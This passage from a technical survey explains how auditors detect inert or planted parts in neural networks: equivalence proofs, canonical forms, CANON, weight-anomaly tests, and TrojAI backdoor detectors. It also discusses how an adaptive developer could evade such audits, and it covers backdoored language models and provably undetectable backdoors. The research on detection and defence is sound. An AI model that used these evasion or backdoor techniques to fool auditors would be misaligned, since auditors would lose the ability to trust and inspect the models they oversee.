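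The same formula gives the number of inputs a test needs. Removing Wang and colleagues' facade from the sentiment model changes about 1% of predictions, so a test on 300 reviews has a 95% chance of finding at least one changed prediction. If an auditor tested 3,000 reviews and 30 predictions changed, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.4%. These figures assume independent inputs. Sentences from the same document resemble one another, so 3,000 sentences from 100 documents are weaker evidence than the same number from different documents.

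The limit also applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. Geirhos and colleagues added silent units to an image classifier without changing its validation accuracy. Testing more photographs would probably not reveal these units, although they respond strongly to the images that feature visualization produces.

The auditor should therefore test optimized inputs too. For silent units, optimizing an input to raise the whole unit's activation works better than optimizing it to increase the difference between the two versions' outputs. On a photograph, the added term is exactly zero and normally stays zero under small changes, so the output difference provides no gradient, while the unit's normal activation does. The filter that Geirhos and colleagues added also contains a share of the unit's original filter, so raising the normal activation tends to activate the silent term as well.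 The auditor can then run both versions on the resulting images. Any disagreement proves that the versions compute different functions, but finding none is only weak evidence that they agree on untested inputs.

### Proving that two networks agree

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes testing a single input from proving a result for every input in a chosen region. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input on which two networks' outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it can show that the region contains no counterexample, the networks are equivalent there within that tolerance.

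In the small network from the introduction, when x1 is always 1 and x2 lies between 0 and 1, the sum inside the ReLU of the first hidden unit, h1, lies between −1 and 0. This proves that h1 always outputs 0, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output. If x1 can also vary between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 2, and the proof fails. Deleting h1 then changes the output at the input (0, 0).

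In deeper networks, a verifier can carry such ranges forward from layer to layer, but they quickly become too wide. Suppose it compares two identical copies of the small network, with both inputs between 0 and 1. From the ranges of the hidden units, it computes that the logit y1 lies between −2 and 5. If it treats the copies separately, it can only establish that the two values of y1 differ by at most 7, although the true difference is always zero.

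Differential verification avoids this problem by tracking the difference between the two networks through every layer. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero and stays there as long as their weights are identical. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example in which this method proves two copies of a network equivalent. The method suits an auditor comparing a model with and without a suspect part, because the two versions are identical up to the layer where that part begins.

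Cancelling groups of dummy neurons are harder to check. In the group described earlier, three neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) and have outgoing weights of 5, −2 and −3 to y1. Each activation lies between 1 and 3, so a verifier that tracks only ranges can bound the group's effect on y1 only to between −10 and 10. A verifier that writes each activation as a formula in x1 and x2 can show that the three contributions cancel, because the sum inside the ReLU is always positive in this region. When the sum can have either sign, such verifiers usually replace the ReLU with an approximation that has a separate error term for each neuron, and these error terms do not cancel.

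The usual remedy is branch and bound, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe in three steps:

1. Try to prove the property with approximate ranges.
2. If this produces an apparent counterexample, run it through the real network to see whether it is a false alarm.
3. After a false alarm, choose a ReLU, treat its input as negative in one case and positive in the other, and repeat the process for each case.

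Within each case, the chosen ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. But the number of cases can double with every split, so 30 splits can produce about a billion. Fukuda and colleagues split on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs instead of on the neuron itself. Their method solved more problems in less time, but it still approximates and cannot solve every problem.

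The kind of tolerance also affects whether it helps to track the difference between two networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) tested the tool VeryDiff, partly on classifiers of handwritten digits. Tracking the difference let VeryDiff verify larger input regions when the outputs had to stay within ε of each other, but slowed it down when the networks only had to choose the same top class. This is probably because the top class depends on the outputs themselves as well as on how much they differ.

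### How hard a proof can be

Two ReLU networks compute the same function exactly when their difference, which is itself a ReLU network, is zero everywhere. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses this fact to show that equivalence can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the networks if they have one hidden layer, but that the problem is coNP-complete if they have two or more. For these deeper networks, it is easy to check whether a given input makes the outputs differ, but no algorithm can always confirm in polynomial time that no such input exists, unless P = NP.

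Allowing a tolerance makes equivalence hard to check even for shallow networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether the single output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold is coNP-hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a similar result for networks with one input and at most four units per layer, where the difficulty comes from depth. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* covers the general case of two networks whose outputs must stay within ε of each other.

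| What the auditor wants to prove | Type of ReLU network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks agree exactly on all inputs | One hidden layer | Polynomial time |
| Two networks agree exactly on all inputs | Two or more hidden layers | coNP-complete |
| Two networks stay within ε of each other | Any number of layers | coNP-complete |
| One output stays below a threshold | One hidden layer | coNP-hard |
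| The output stays within 1/8 of zero for inputs from 0 to 1 | One input, four units per layer | coNP-complete |

These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Even so, the networks that researchers verify are small. Fukuda and colleagues tested whether similar inputs always give similar outputs, which resembles an equivalence check because it compares two runs. Their 817 problems involved networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, all of them far smaller networks than a current language model.

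Some tools check equivalence for large language models by comparing sequences of operations. They can find a programming error, but they do not show whether particular weights are inert. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. It also describes TrainVerify, which checks that dividing a model's training among many processors leaves the calculation unchanged.

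An auditor can sometimes avoid a proof about the whole network by proving that a part always adds exactly zero to the next layer's input. This is a stronger condition than leaving the network's outputs unchanged, because it means nothing later in the network can depend on the part. For a group of units whose contributions cancel, the proof is a short calculation with the weights.

### When the weights reveal surplus units

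Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a symmetry, and ReLU networks always have two kinds. First, the units in a layer can swap places if their connections move with them. Second, a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, doubling the incoming weights and bias of h1 gives ReLU(−4·x1 + 2·x2 + 2), and halving its outgoing weights changes them from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5.

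Because of these symmetries, an auditor cannot test equivalence just by comparing weights. The auditor should first convert each network to a canonical form, a single standard version for all networks that compute the same function. This involves removing surplus units and then fixing the order and scale of the rest.

Mathematicians understand this best for a simple network with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1:

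f(x) = d + Σ_i a_i·tanh(b_i·x + c_i)

As Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, explains, Sussmann proved in 1992 that such a network has more units than it needs if and only if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. A unit's outgoing weight a_i is zero.
2. A unit's incoming weight b_i is zero, so that it contributes only a constant.
3. Two units have the same incoming weight and bias.
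4. One unit's incoming weight and bias are the negatives of another's.

Sussmann also showed that if none of these conditions holds, the only symmetries are swapping units and reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights. The four checks therefore find every surplus unit in this type of network. They also find cancelling groups, because the units in such a group share their incoming weights. The auditor can merge them under the third condition, which leaves one unit with an outgoing weight of zero, and that unit meets the first condition.

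Farrugia-Roberts turns the conditions into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network. Sorting the units by their weights puts matching units next to each other, so the running time for h units grows as h·log h. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) extends this to a canonical form by making the remaining incoming weights positive and putting the units in a fixed order. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their canonical forms are identical. A 1997 procedure only adjusted signs and sorted the units, so it could give different results for equivalent networks if they contained surplus units.

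The theory for ReLU networks is less complete. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve the function of every network with such an architecture. For each such architecture, they constructed a network and showed that every network with the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy of it.

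Other networks with the same architecture can have additional symmetries. For instance, if a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the amount of redundancy varies with the weights, so an auditor cannot calculate it from the architecture alone. The theorem also does not cover the MLPs in language models, because their hidden layers are wider than their inputs.

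No fast algebraic method can find every inert part of a deep ReLU network unless P = NP. A developer could add the output of a sub-network with two hidden layers to a model's output. The sub-network is exactly inert only if it outputs zero on every input, and deciding whether it does is the coNP-complete problem described above. A fast algebraic search can therefore prove that particular parts are inert, but it cannot always show that none remain.

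### Yan and colleagues' elimination algorithm

Yan and colleagues considered how well three kinds of defender could remove their dummy neurons. A partially knowledgeable defender knows only that dummy neurons may be present, and has to look for neurons with statistically unusual weights. A skilled defender knows exactly how the attack works, and a fully knowledgeable defender also has the original network. For the skilled defender, Yan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that processes each layer in three steps:

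1. Divide each neuron's incoming weights by their overall size, and group neurons whose results match.
2. Merge each group into one neuron with the shared incoming weights. To get its outgoing weights, multiply each member's outgoing weights by the size from step 1, then add them up.
3. Delete any neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

The table applies this to an enlarged version of the small network's hidden layer. The three incoming numbers are the weight from x1, the weight from x2 and the bias, and the outgoing numbers are the weights to y1 and y2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses each neuron's bias to measure its scale.

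| Neuron | Incoming | Scale | Outgoing | Outgoing × scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 1, 1 | 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| B | −4, 2, 2 | 2 | −1.5, −1 | −3, −2 |
| C | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | −1, −2 | −1, −2 |
| D | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6, −3 | 6, −3 |
| E | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | −2, 1 | −6, 3 |
| F | 1, −1, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Dividing B's incoming numbers by 2 gives the same result as A, so the algorithm merges the two. Their scaled outgoing weights add up to 2 and −1, h1's original outgoing weights. D and E also match, but their scaled outgoing weights add up to zero, so the algorithm deletes the merged neuron. It also deletes F. C is the original h2 and has no match. This reduces the six neurons to the original two, and both versions give logits of 3 and −1 at the input (0, 0).

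The algorithm has to start at the first hidden layer and work forward. Each neuron added to one layer gives every neuron in the next layer an extra incoming weight. These extra weights can differ between neurons in a cancelling group, so the neurons no longer appear proportional. Once the algorithm has cleaned the earlier layer, the extra weights disappear or cancel, and the proportionality can be detected again.

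In tests on all nine watermarking schemes, the algorithm removed every dummy neuron. But the watermarks were still unreadable, with adjusted error rates from 51.79% to 62.37% (Yan and colleagues count a watermark as removed above 50%). This is because the attack had also rescaled the neurons. Many combinations of scales compute the same function, and a defender without the original network cannot tell which one the owner used.

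A fully knowledgeable defender can recover the order and scale by comparing the cleaned network with the original. Yan and colleagues state that this restores the watermark with some extra computation, but give no measurements.

The failure when the original network is unavailable matters much less to an auditor looking for inert parts than to a watermark's owner, because the algorithm still removed the surplus neurons and the auditor can repeat a diagnostic on the smaller network. Activation statistics, unlike input gradients, depend on the network's internal scale, so the auditor should rescale every neuron by the same rule before comparing two networks.

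### CANON

Jiang and colleagues' method, CANON, extends this approach to networks with branches. It compares neurons mainly by their activations. This helps when earlier layers also contain dummy neurons, because the dummy neurons' contributions have already cancelled by the time the activations are computed. The method has four stages.

First, CANON runs a set of probe inputs through the network and records how active each channel is. The pattern of active and inactive responses becomes the channel's signature, and channels with the same signature go into one group. Suppose three channels respond to five probe images as follows:

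| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

All three are active on images 2, 3 and 5, so they have the same signature.

CANON then tests for proportionality. Q is always 1.5 times P, so CANON keeps them together. The ratio of R to P varies from 0.5 to 2, so CANON treats R as a separate channel.

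CANON then merges or drops each proportional group. It multiplies each channel's outgoing weights by the channel's ratio and adds the results. If P has an outgoing weight of 3 and Q has −2, the total is 3 + 1.5·(−2) = 0. CANON drops the pair if the total is close to zero in every layer that takes input from the pair. If Q's weight is −1 instead, the total is 1.5, and CANON merges Q into P and gives P that weight.

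Finally, CANON rewrites every later layer that used the old channels. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, both branches need the same channels in the same order, so changing one requires a matching change to the other. If the network instead places the outputs side by side, CANON can reduce each branch separately.

Unrelated channels could easily look proportional on five probe images, and no finite set of probes can prove that two channels are proportional on every input. CANON therefore also checks that the weights are consistent with the match. It estimates a ratio only when a channel is active on a minimum number of probes, so it could not match Geirhos and colleagues' silent units by proportionality using photographs alone.

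Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four image classifiers, ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet, with the same nine watermarking schemes. They used five versions of the attack and added 20% or 50% more channels. In all 360 combinations, CANON restored the layers carrying the watermark to match those of the original network, apart from the order and scale of the channels. Accuracy did not change. A run usually took around ten seconds.

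For every watermarking scheme, CANON also changed none of the layers in the clean networks (21 in ResNet-18, 82 in EfficientNet, 95 in InceptionV3 and 121 in DenseNet). This fits the theory, since exactly redundant units are extremely unlikely if weights are random. Farrugia-Roberts cautions that trained weights are not random and that training may favour simpler solutions. A match would still be good evidence of tampering in networks like these four, but an auditor should first check clean models of the relevant type.

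The 100% success rate depends on having the original network, because Jiang and colleagues used it to put the recovered channels back in order. They also reported how much of each watermark was readable without this reordering. With 20% extra channels, eight of the nine schemes scored between 0.33 and 0.61, where guessing would give about 0.5. The ninth, RIGA, scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the attack's deliberate shuffling and rescaling of channels. They tested this on ResNet-18 by leaving out both changes. Five schemes then scored 1.00 when the attack had added zero-weight neurons or cancelling groups. But when it had split neurons, eight schemes still scored only between 0.55 and 0.63. Shuffling and rescaling therefore explain only part of the low scores. The researchers note that merging channels can itself change their order.

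Most of the tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Jiang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, and again recovered every watermark, even after doubling the number of channels. The choice of images probably matters less than the type of network, because CANON does not carry its changes across attention or LayerNorm. LayerNorm, used in many language models, rescales each activation using the average and spread of all of them, so deleting one input channel can change every output channel.

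Some searches may still be possible inside a language model. An MLP's hidden units usually lie between two weight matrices with no LayerNorm separating them. Farrugia-Roberts notes that much of his analysis applies to single feed-forward layers within larger networks and to other activation functions. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but the smoother activation functions in many language models lack this property. The simplest cancelling groups in those models therefore need identical incoming weights, which makes them easier to find.

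### Parts that are inert only within a tolerance

The elimination algorithm and CANON both look for relationships that are exact up to rounding error. A facade has no such relationships. Wang and colleagues trained its scores to be nearly equal, and its channels need not be copies of one another or have outgoing weights that cancel. Both methods would probably return the merged model unchanged, even though the facade supplies most of the gradient attribution.

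An auditor can also look for units that are almost redundant. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that treats small weights as zero and groups units whose incoming weights and biases are within ε of each other. Its running time grows at most with the square of the number of units. It gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest network the auditor could reach by changing each weight by at most ε. Finding the true minimum is NP-complete, so the fast algorithm will sometimes miss a smaller network.

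Closeness in weights is also a poor guide to closeness in outputs. For example, ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(1.01·x + 1), with outgoing weights of 1,000 and −1,000, look like a cancelling pair because their incoming weights differ by only 0.01 and their outgoing weights add up to zero. At x = 1, however, they contribute 2,000 − 2,010 = −10, so deleting them would change the output by 10. Conversely, deleting a facade can remove many sizeable weights but barely change the output. An auditor therefore has to measure how any near-match affects the output, and cannot clear a network just because it has no near-matches.

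Equivalence checking with a tolerance is better suited to a facade, but the merged model is much larger than the networks that Fukuda and colleagues verified. If the auditor has already located the facade, the proof only needs to cover the facade. The merged model adds the facade's scores g to the original scores, so the log-odds between two answers change by the difference between their scores in g. If a verifier could show that no two of the facade's scores differ by more than 0.1 on any input, removing the facade could change the odds between any two answers by at most about 11%. A transformer the size of the facade is still difficult to verify, though.

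Such a proof would limit only the facade's effect on the outputs. The scores with and without the facade can always stay within 0.1 of each other and still have very different gradients, so the auditor would also have to compare the gradients.

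## Looking for anomalies in the weights

Statistical tests look for weights that are unusual compared with the rest of their layer or with other models, or that have an unusual pattern of connections. Unlike the elimination algorithm and CANON, these tests do not need exact matches between neurons. They do not run the model, so they need no test inputs and can examine parts that normal inputs never activate. However, researchers developed many of them to find backdoors rather than inert parts.

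### Unusual neurons

The simplest test is to list each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one vector and look for vectors unlike the others in the same layer. In the small network from the introduction, h1 becomes (−2, 1, 2, −1) and h2 becomes (1, 2, −1, −2). The dummy neuron with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 0 becomes (1, −1, 0, 0).

Yan and colleagues tried two versions of this test on their dummy neurons. The first used k-means clustering, which sorts the vectors into a fixed number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors, until nothing changes. They treated the neurons in the abnormal cluster as dummies. The second picked out neurons that did not fit the layer's general pattern, using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which the vectors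 vary most.

Both versions caught zero-weight neurons most often and split neurons least often. Zero-weight neurons are easy to spot in a wide layer. If a neuron has 512 outgoing weights drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the length of its outgoing weight vector is about 1.13 and varies by only about 3% between neurons. Yan and colleagues explain that split neurons are harder to find because their weights follow the same distribution as those of normal neurons. Split neurons take their incoming weights from a real neuron, whereas the incoming weights of a cancelling group are drawn at random.

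False alarms are likely because k-means divides even a clean layer into the chosen number of clusters, and trained layers naturally have outliers. Some of these outliers are vital, like the two weights in OLMo-1B whose removal ruined the model.

The test also checks neurons one at a time. A facade's neurons come from an ordinary trained network and may each look normal, so an auditor has to examine how they connect to the rest of the model.

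### A separate network inside the model

When Wang and colleagues merge a facade with the original model, each linear layer gets the weight matrix

W = [ W_orig, 0 ; 0, W_g ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, W_orig holds the original weights and W_g holds the facade's. With 768 original channels and 256 facade channels, the two zero blocks make up 37.5% of the matrix. An unpruned network normally has almost no weights of exactly zero.

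The blocks may not be visible at first, because units can appear in any order. If the zeros are exact, an auditor can start at one unit and follow every nonzero weight to other units, leaving out the final layer, where the two networks' scores are combined. This search never crosses from one network to the other.

If some weak connections exist, the auditor can instead group units by connection strength. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph in which each unit is a point and each weight's absolute value is the strength of a link. They measure how well a division separates the groups X_1 to X_k by its normalized cut:

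n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links from group i to other groups, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the strengths of all the links at each of the group's units. Links inside the group count twice, once at each end. A low value means that the groups are weakly connected to each other.

Suppose units p and q feed units r and s with these weights:

| | To r | To s |
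|---|---|---|
| From p | 0.1 | 4 |
| From q | −3 | 0.1 |

The table below compares the three ways of dividing the four units into pairs.

| Groups | Links between groups | Volumes | N-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, s and q, r | 0.2 | 8.2 and 6.2 | 0.057 |
| p, r and q, s | 7 | 7.2 and 7.2 | 1.944 |
| p, q and r, s | 7.2 | 7.2 and 7.2 | 2 |

The first division is clearly the best. Listing s before r would put the large weights on the diagonal and make the two blocks visible.

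A real network has too many divisions to compare, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one. It computes eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹M, where M holds the link strengths, D holds each unit's total, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors give each unit coordinates that place strongly linked units close together. In the example, the second eigenvector gives p and s the value 1 and q and r the value −1.32, so k-means easily separates the pairs.

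The lowest n-cut in a deep network may come from separating early layers from late ones, because only one weight matrix connects them. For example, if a network has five matrices with the same total strength, cutting at the middle one gives an n-cut of 0.4 but no information about a hidden network. An auditor trying to find a facade should therefore look for groups that each contain units from every layer.

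### Natural modularity and false alarms

Ordinary networks also contain groups of strongly connected units. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Each of the six large image classifiers they tested divided more cleanly into 12 groups than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. An auditor who treated that result as a sign of tampering would have wrongly flagged all six.

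The rate varies with the training data. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a similar test with four groups and 320 shuffled copies. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten networks trained on small colour photographs, only one had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs.

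The n-cut is more useful to an auditor than the comparison with shuffled copies, because the differences from those copies were small. For small pruned networks divided into four groups, Filan and colleagues found average n-cuts between 1.73 and 2.00, while the shuffled copies averaged between 1.99 and 2.04. A facade with no connections to the original model can be separated from it with an n-cut of zero. With two groups, none of the networks trained on digits or clothing was significantly more modular than its shuffled copies, perhaps because the networks and their copies both divided most easily between early and late layers.

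In one important exception, Filan and colleagues occasionally found near-zero n-cuts after training with L2 regularization, a common technique that penalizes large weights. Small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest of the network. The researchers retrained those networks because the low values did not describe the network as a whole. These disconnected groups would look much like planted ones to an auditor.

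A developer may also have good reasons to make a network modular, such as to make it easier to understand. Filan and colleagues did this in fully connected networks, without reducing accuracy, by strengthening the initial weights within randomly chosen groups of neurons and weakening those between groups.

Their experiments covered only image classifiers. For language models, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures the potential connection between any two parts as

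C = ‖R·W‖ / (‖R‖·‖W‖)

where W is the matrix one part uses to write to the residual stream, R is the matrix a later part uses to read from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d for a stream with d dimensions, so C would typically be about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. In the basic facade, C is exactly zero between any original head and any facade head. A low value for a single pair means little, because 70% to 89% of head pairs in ordinary models are far from the chance level, some above it and some below. A whole set of heads with no connection to any of the others would be much more unusual.

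### Differences from a reference model

An auditor with a trusted earlier copy can subtract its weights and examine only what has changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for language models with a public base version. They apply SVD to the difference:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ_i σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

Each term is a rank-one piece, like those in VPD, and its size is the singular value σ_i. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest pieces from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 40 output directions u_i per layer.

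The weights are enough to find these directions, but testing what they do requires running the model on inputs. The method records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on ordinary conversations, then flags any input whose similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range. After n ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 ordinary inputs.

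The main tests used models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which the researchers attribute to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The false alarm rate was below 1% in all nine. The researchers also tested three models trained to forget a topic, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. The method flagged 36% to 95% of responses to questions about the forgotten material, with a false alarm rate of at most 1.8%.

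These rates are for detecting inputs, not tampered models or inert parts. Large weight differences are normal after fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three widely used models and found directions linked to mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The directions can reveal real changes in behaviour. Qwen 2.5 had the most emoji directions and used emoji in 50% of responses where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1.

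Detecting a facade would require an extra step, because a merged layer is larger than the original and the two matrices cannot be subtracted directly. An auditor who knows which channels correspond can fill the original's missing rows and columns with zeros. If the original weights are unchanged, the difference then contains only the facade's block, and every singular vector with a nonzero singular value lies entirely in the facade's channels. Fine-tuning would add other differences, and a facade with small weights might fall outside the top 20 singular vectors.

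Without a base model, the auditor can apply SVD to the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan report that this detected backdoors perfectly in some models but did little better than guessing in others.

### Classifiers trained on many models

Another approach is to collect many clean and tampered models and train a classifier to tell them apart. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA held a series of competitions to detect backdoors. The organisers gave competitors labelled models to build detectors with, then tested the detectors on models they had held back.

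*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows why training a classifier helps. In one competition, the average size of the weight matrices did not separate clean models from tampered ones at all, but a classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time. The paper's own method subtracts the weights of a reference model, adjusts each matrix to a standard scale, and fits a linear classifier to the 1,000 most informative weights.

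The table compares this method with a second detector, which uses summary statistics such as averages, extremes and singular values. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its results. The scores are AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

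| Round | Task | Individual weights | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
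| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 |

A detector's AUC allows a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can catch 90% of tampered models while flagging about 2% of clean ones. To catch the same share, a detector would flag about 15% of clean models at an AUC of 0.95 and about 63% at 0.75. Even a 15% false-alarm rate is high if tampering is rare. At that rate, if one model in a hundred has been tampered with, only about 6% of the flagged models would be tampered ones.

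In round 13, the training examples were not representative of the test models, which had different triggers and came from a different distribution. As a result, the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The only detector to score above 0.8 searched for the trigger, which is not possible for an inert part.

The order of the units matters here too. Networks trained from random starting weights put similar units in different positions, so Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix by size. For one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. It reduced performance on image models fine-tuned from a common starting point, probably because their units were already in corresponding positions. The method generally needed about 50 training models, which would be expensive for large language models.

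Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works less well on larger models, which they attribute to these models having more room for many small changes. The programme did not cover models much above seven billion parameters. Clean models can also cause false alarms. Some learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors, and pruning or lower numerical precision can alter the weights in similar ways.

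It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to inert parts. One TrojAI team looked for an output class whose final-layer weights have an unusually large sum, because many backdoors push every input towards one class, but a part that leaves the outputs unchanged need not favour any class. An auditor could train a new classifier on clean models with and without known facades. However, Huster and colleagues' method compares models with matching layer sizes, and the basic facade changes those sizes, so the classifier might learn to recognize the size instead of the facade.

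### Following up an anomaly

An auditor who finds an anomaly in the weights still has to confirm by ablation that the anomalous part is inert and distorts a diagnostic. If the anomaly is a block of units, the auditor should remove the whole block at once.

Removal can also show that an unusual group is essential. Wang's communication map of GPT-2 small uses only the weights to divide the attention heads into communities. Removing one community eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence.

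A classifier's score is harder to follow up because it applies to the whole model. If the classifier is linear, the auditor can see which of the model's weights contributed most to the score and test the parts of the network that contain them. But if the method sorted the weights first, the classifier's features don't correspond to fixed positions in the original matrix, and the auditor would have to trace each one back.

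## How the tests hold up against a developer who expects them

Most of the experiments described so far used parts that nobody had designed to withstand the test. A developer who expects an audit can design a part to withstand the likely tests. Security researchers call such an opponent adaptive. Good results against other parts are only weak evidence that a test would work against an adaptive developer's part.

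### What each test costs the developer

A test can be useful even if a developer can prepare for it, as long as the preparation has a drawback for the developer. For example, a part that distorts a comparison of outputs over a finite step must also change the outputs, and an auditor with a reference model can see that change.

If a network works without a part, an auditor can remove that part by ablation or pruning and measure again. To prevent this, the developer could make the network depend on the part, but the part would then no longer be inert, and accuracy might fall. The accuracy lost in defeating a diagnostic ranges from 0.3 percentage points in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments to at least 30 in Bareeva and colleagues' narrowest networks.

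Searches for matching or isolated units can reveal the simplest designs. A developer who expects these searches has to either accept small changes in the network's outputs or add something larger and more elaborate to the network.

An auditor can make evasion even harder by choosing the tests after the developer has handed over the final weights. Suppose there are ten possible tests, the developer has prepared the model for seven, and the auditor picks three at random. The chance that the developer prepared for all three is 29%. If the developer had prepared for only three of the ten, the chance would be below 1%.

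| Test | Access needed | Inert parts it can catch | What it assumes about the developer | Tried against an adaptive developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing attributions | Gradients and many queries | Facades | Did not also weaken the model's own gradients | Yes, with mixed results |
| Screening by effect and share | Weights, test inputs, clean models | Parts with a large share of the diagnostic | Kept the part within a group that the auditor scores | No published trial |
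| Ablation, single and joint | Weights and test inputs | Any part the auditor has located | Did not make the network depend on the part | No published trial |
| Splitting directions, parameter decomposition | Weights and activations | Disconnected directions, possibly cancelling groups | Nothing, for directions the next layer ignores | No published trial |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | Weights, data, permission to change the model | Silent units, and facades that the score ranks low | Did not make the part look important to the score | Only on backdoors |
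| Equivalence proof | Weights of both versions | Any suspected part, in small networks | Nothing | A completed proof holds against anyone |
| Elimination algorithm, CANON | Weights, plus probe inputs for CANON | Dummy neurons | Used simple, exact relationships | Yes, on disguised and combined dummy neurons |
| Weight anomalies | Weights, sometimes other models | Isolated sub-networks, unusual neurons | Left unusual weights or connections | Partly, on dummy neurons |

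Yan and colleagues designed their dummy neurons to withstand inspection, so the searches they tried were tested against a developer who had prepared for them. Jiang and colleagues set a harder test. They let the attacker combine several types of dummy neuron across layers and branches, and tested CANON without giving it information about how the attack worked. An attack designed to evade CANON would be harder still. CANON also needs to trace where each channel goes, which requires a network that performs the same sequence of operations on every input.

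Liu and colleagues concluded that neither pruning nor fine-tuning alone was enough against a sophisticated backdoor attacker, so they combined the two.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tests will not solve every problem of this kind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a developer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. These backdoors let anyone with a secret key change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography have no efficient solution.

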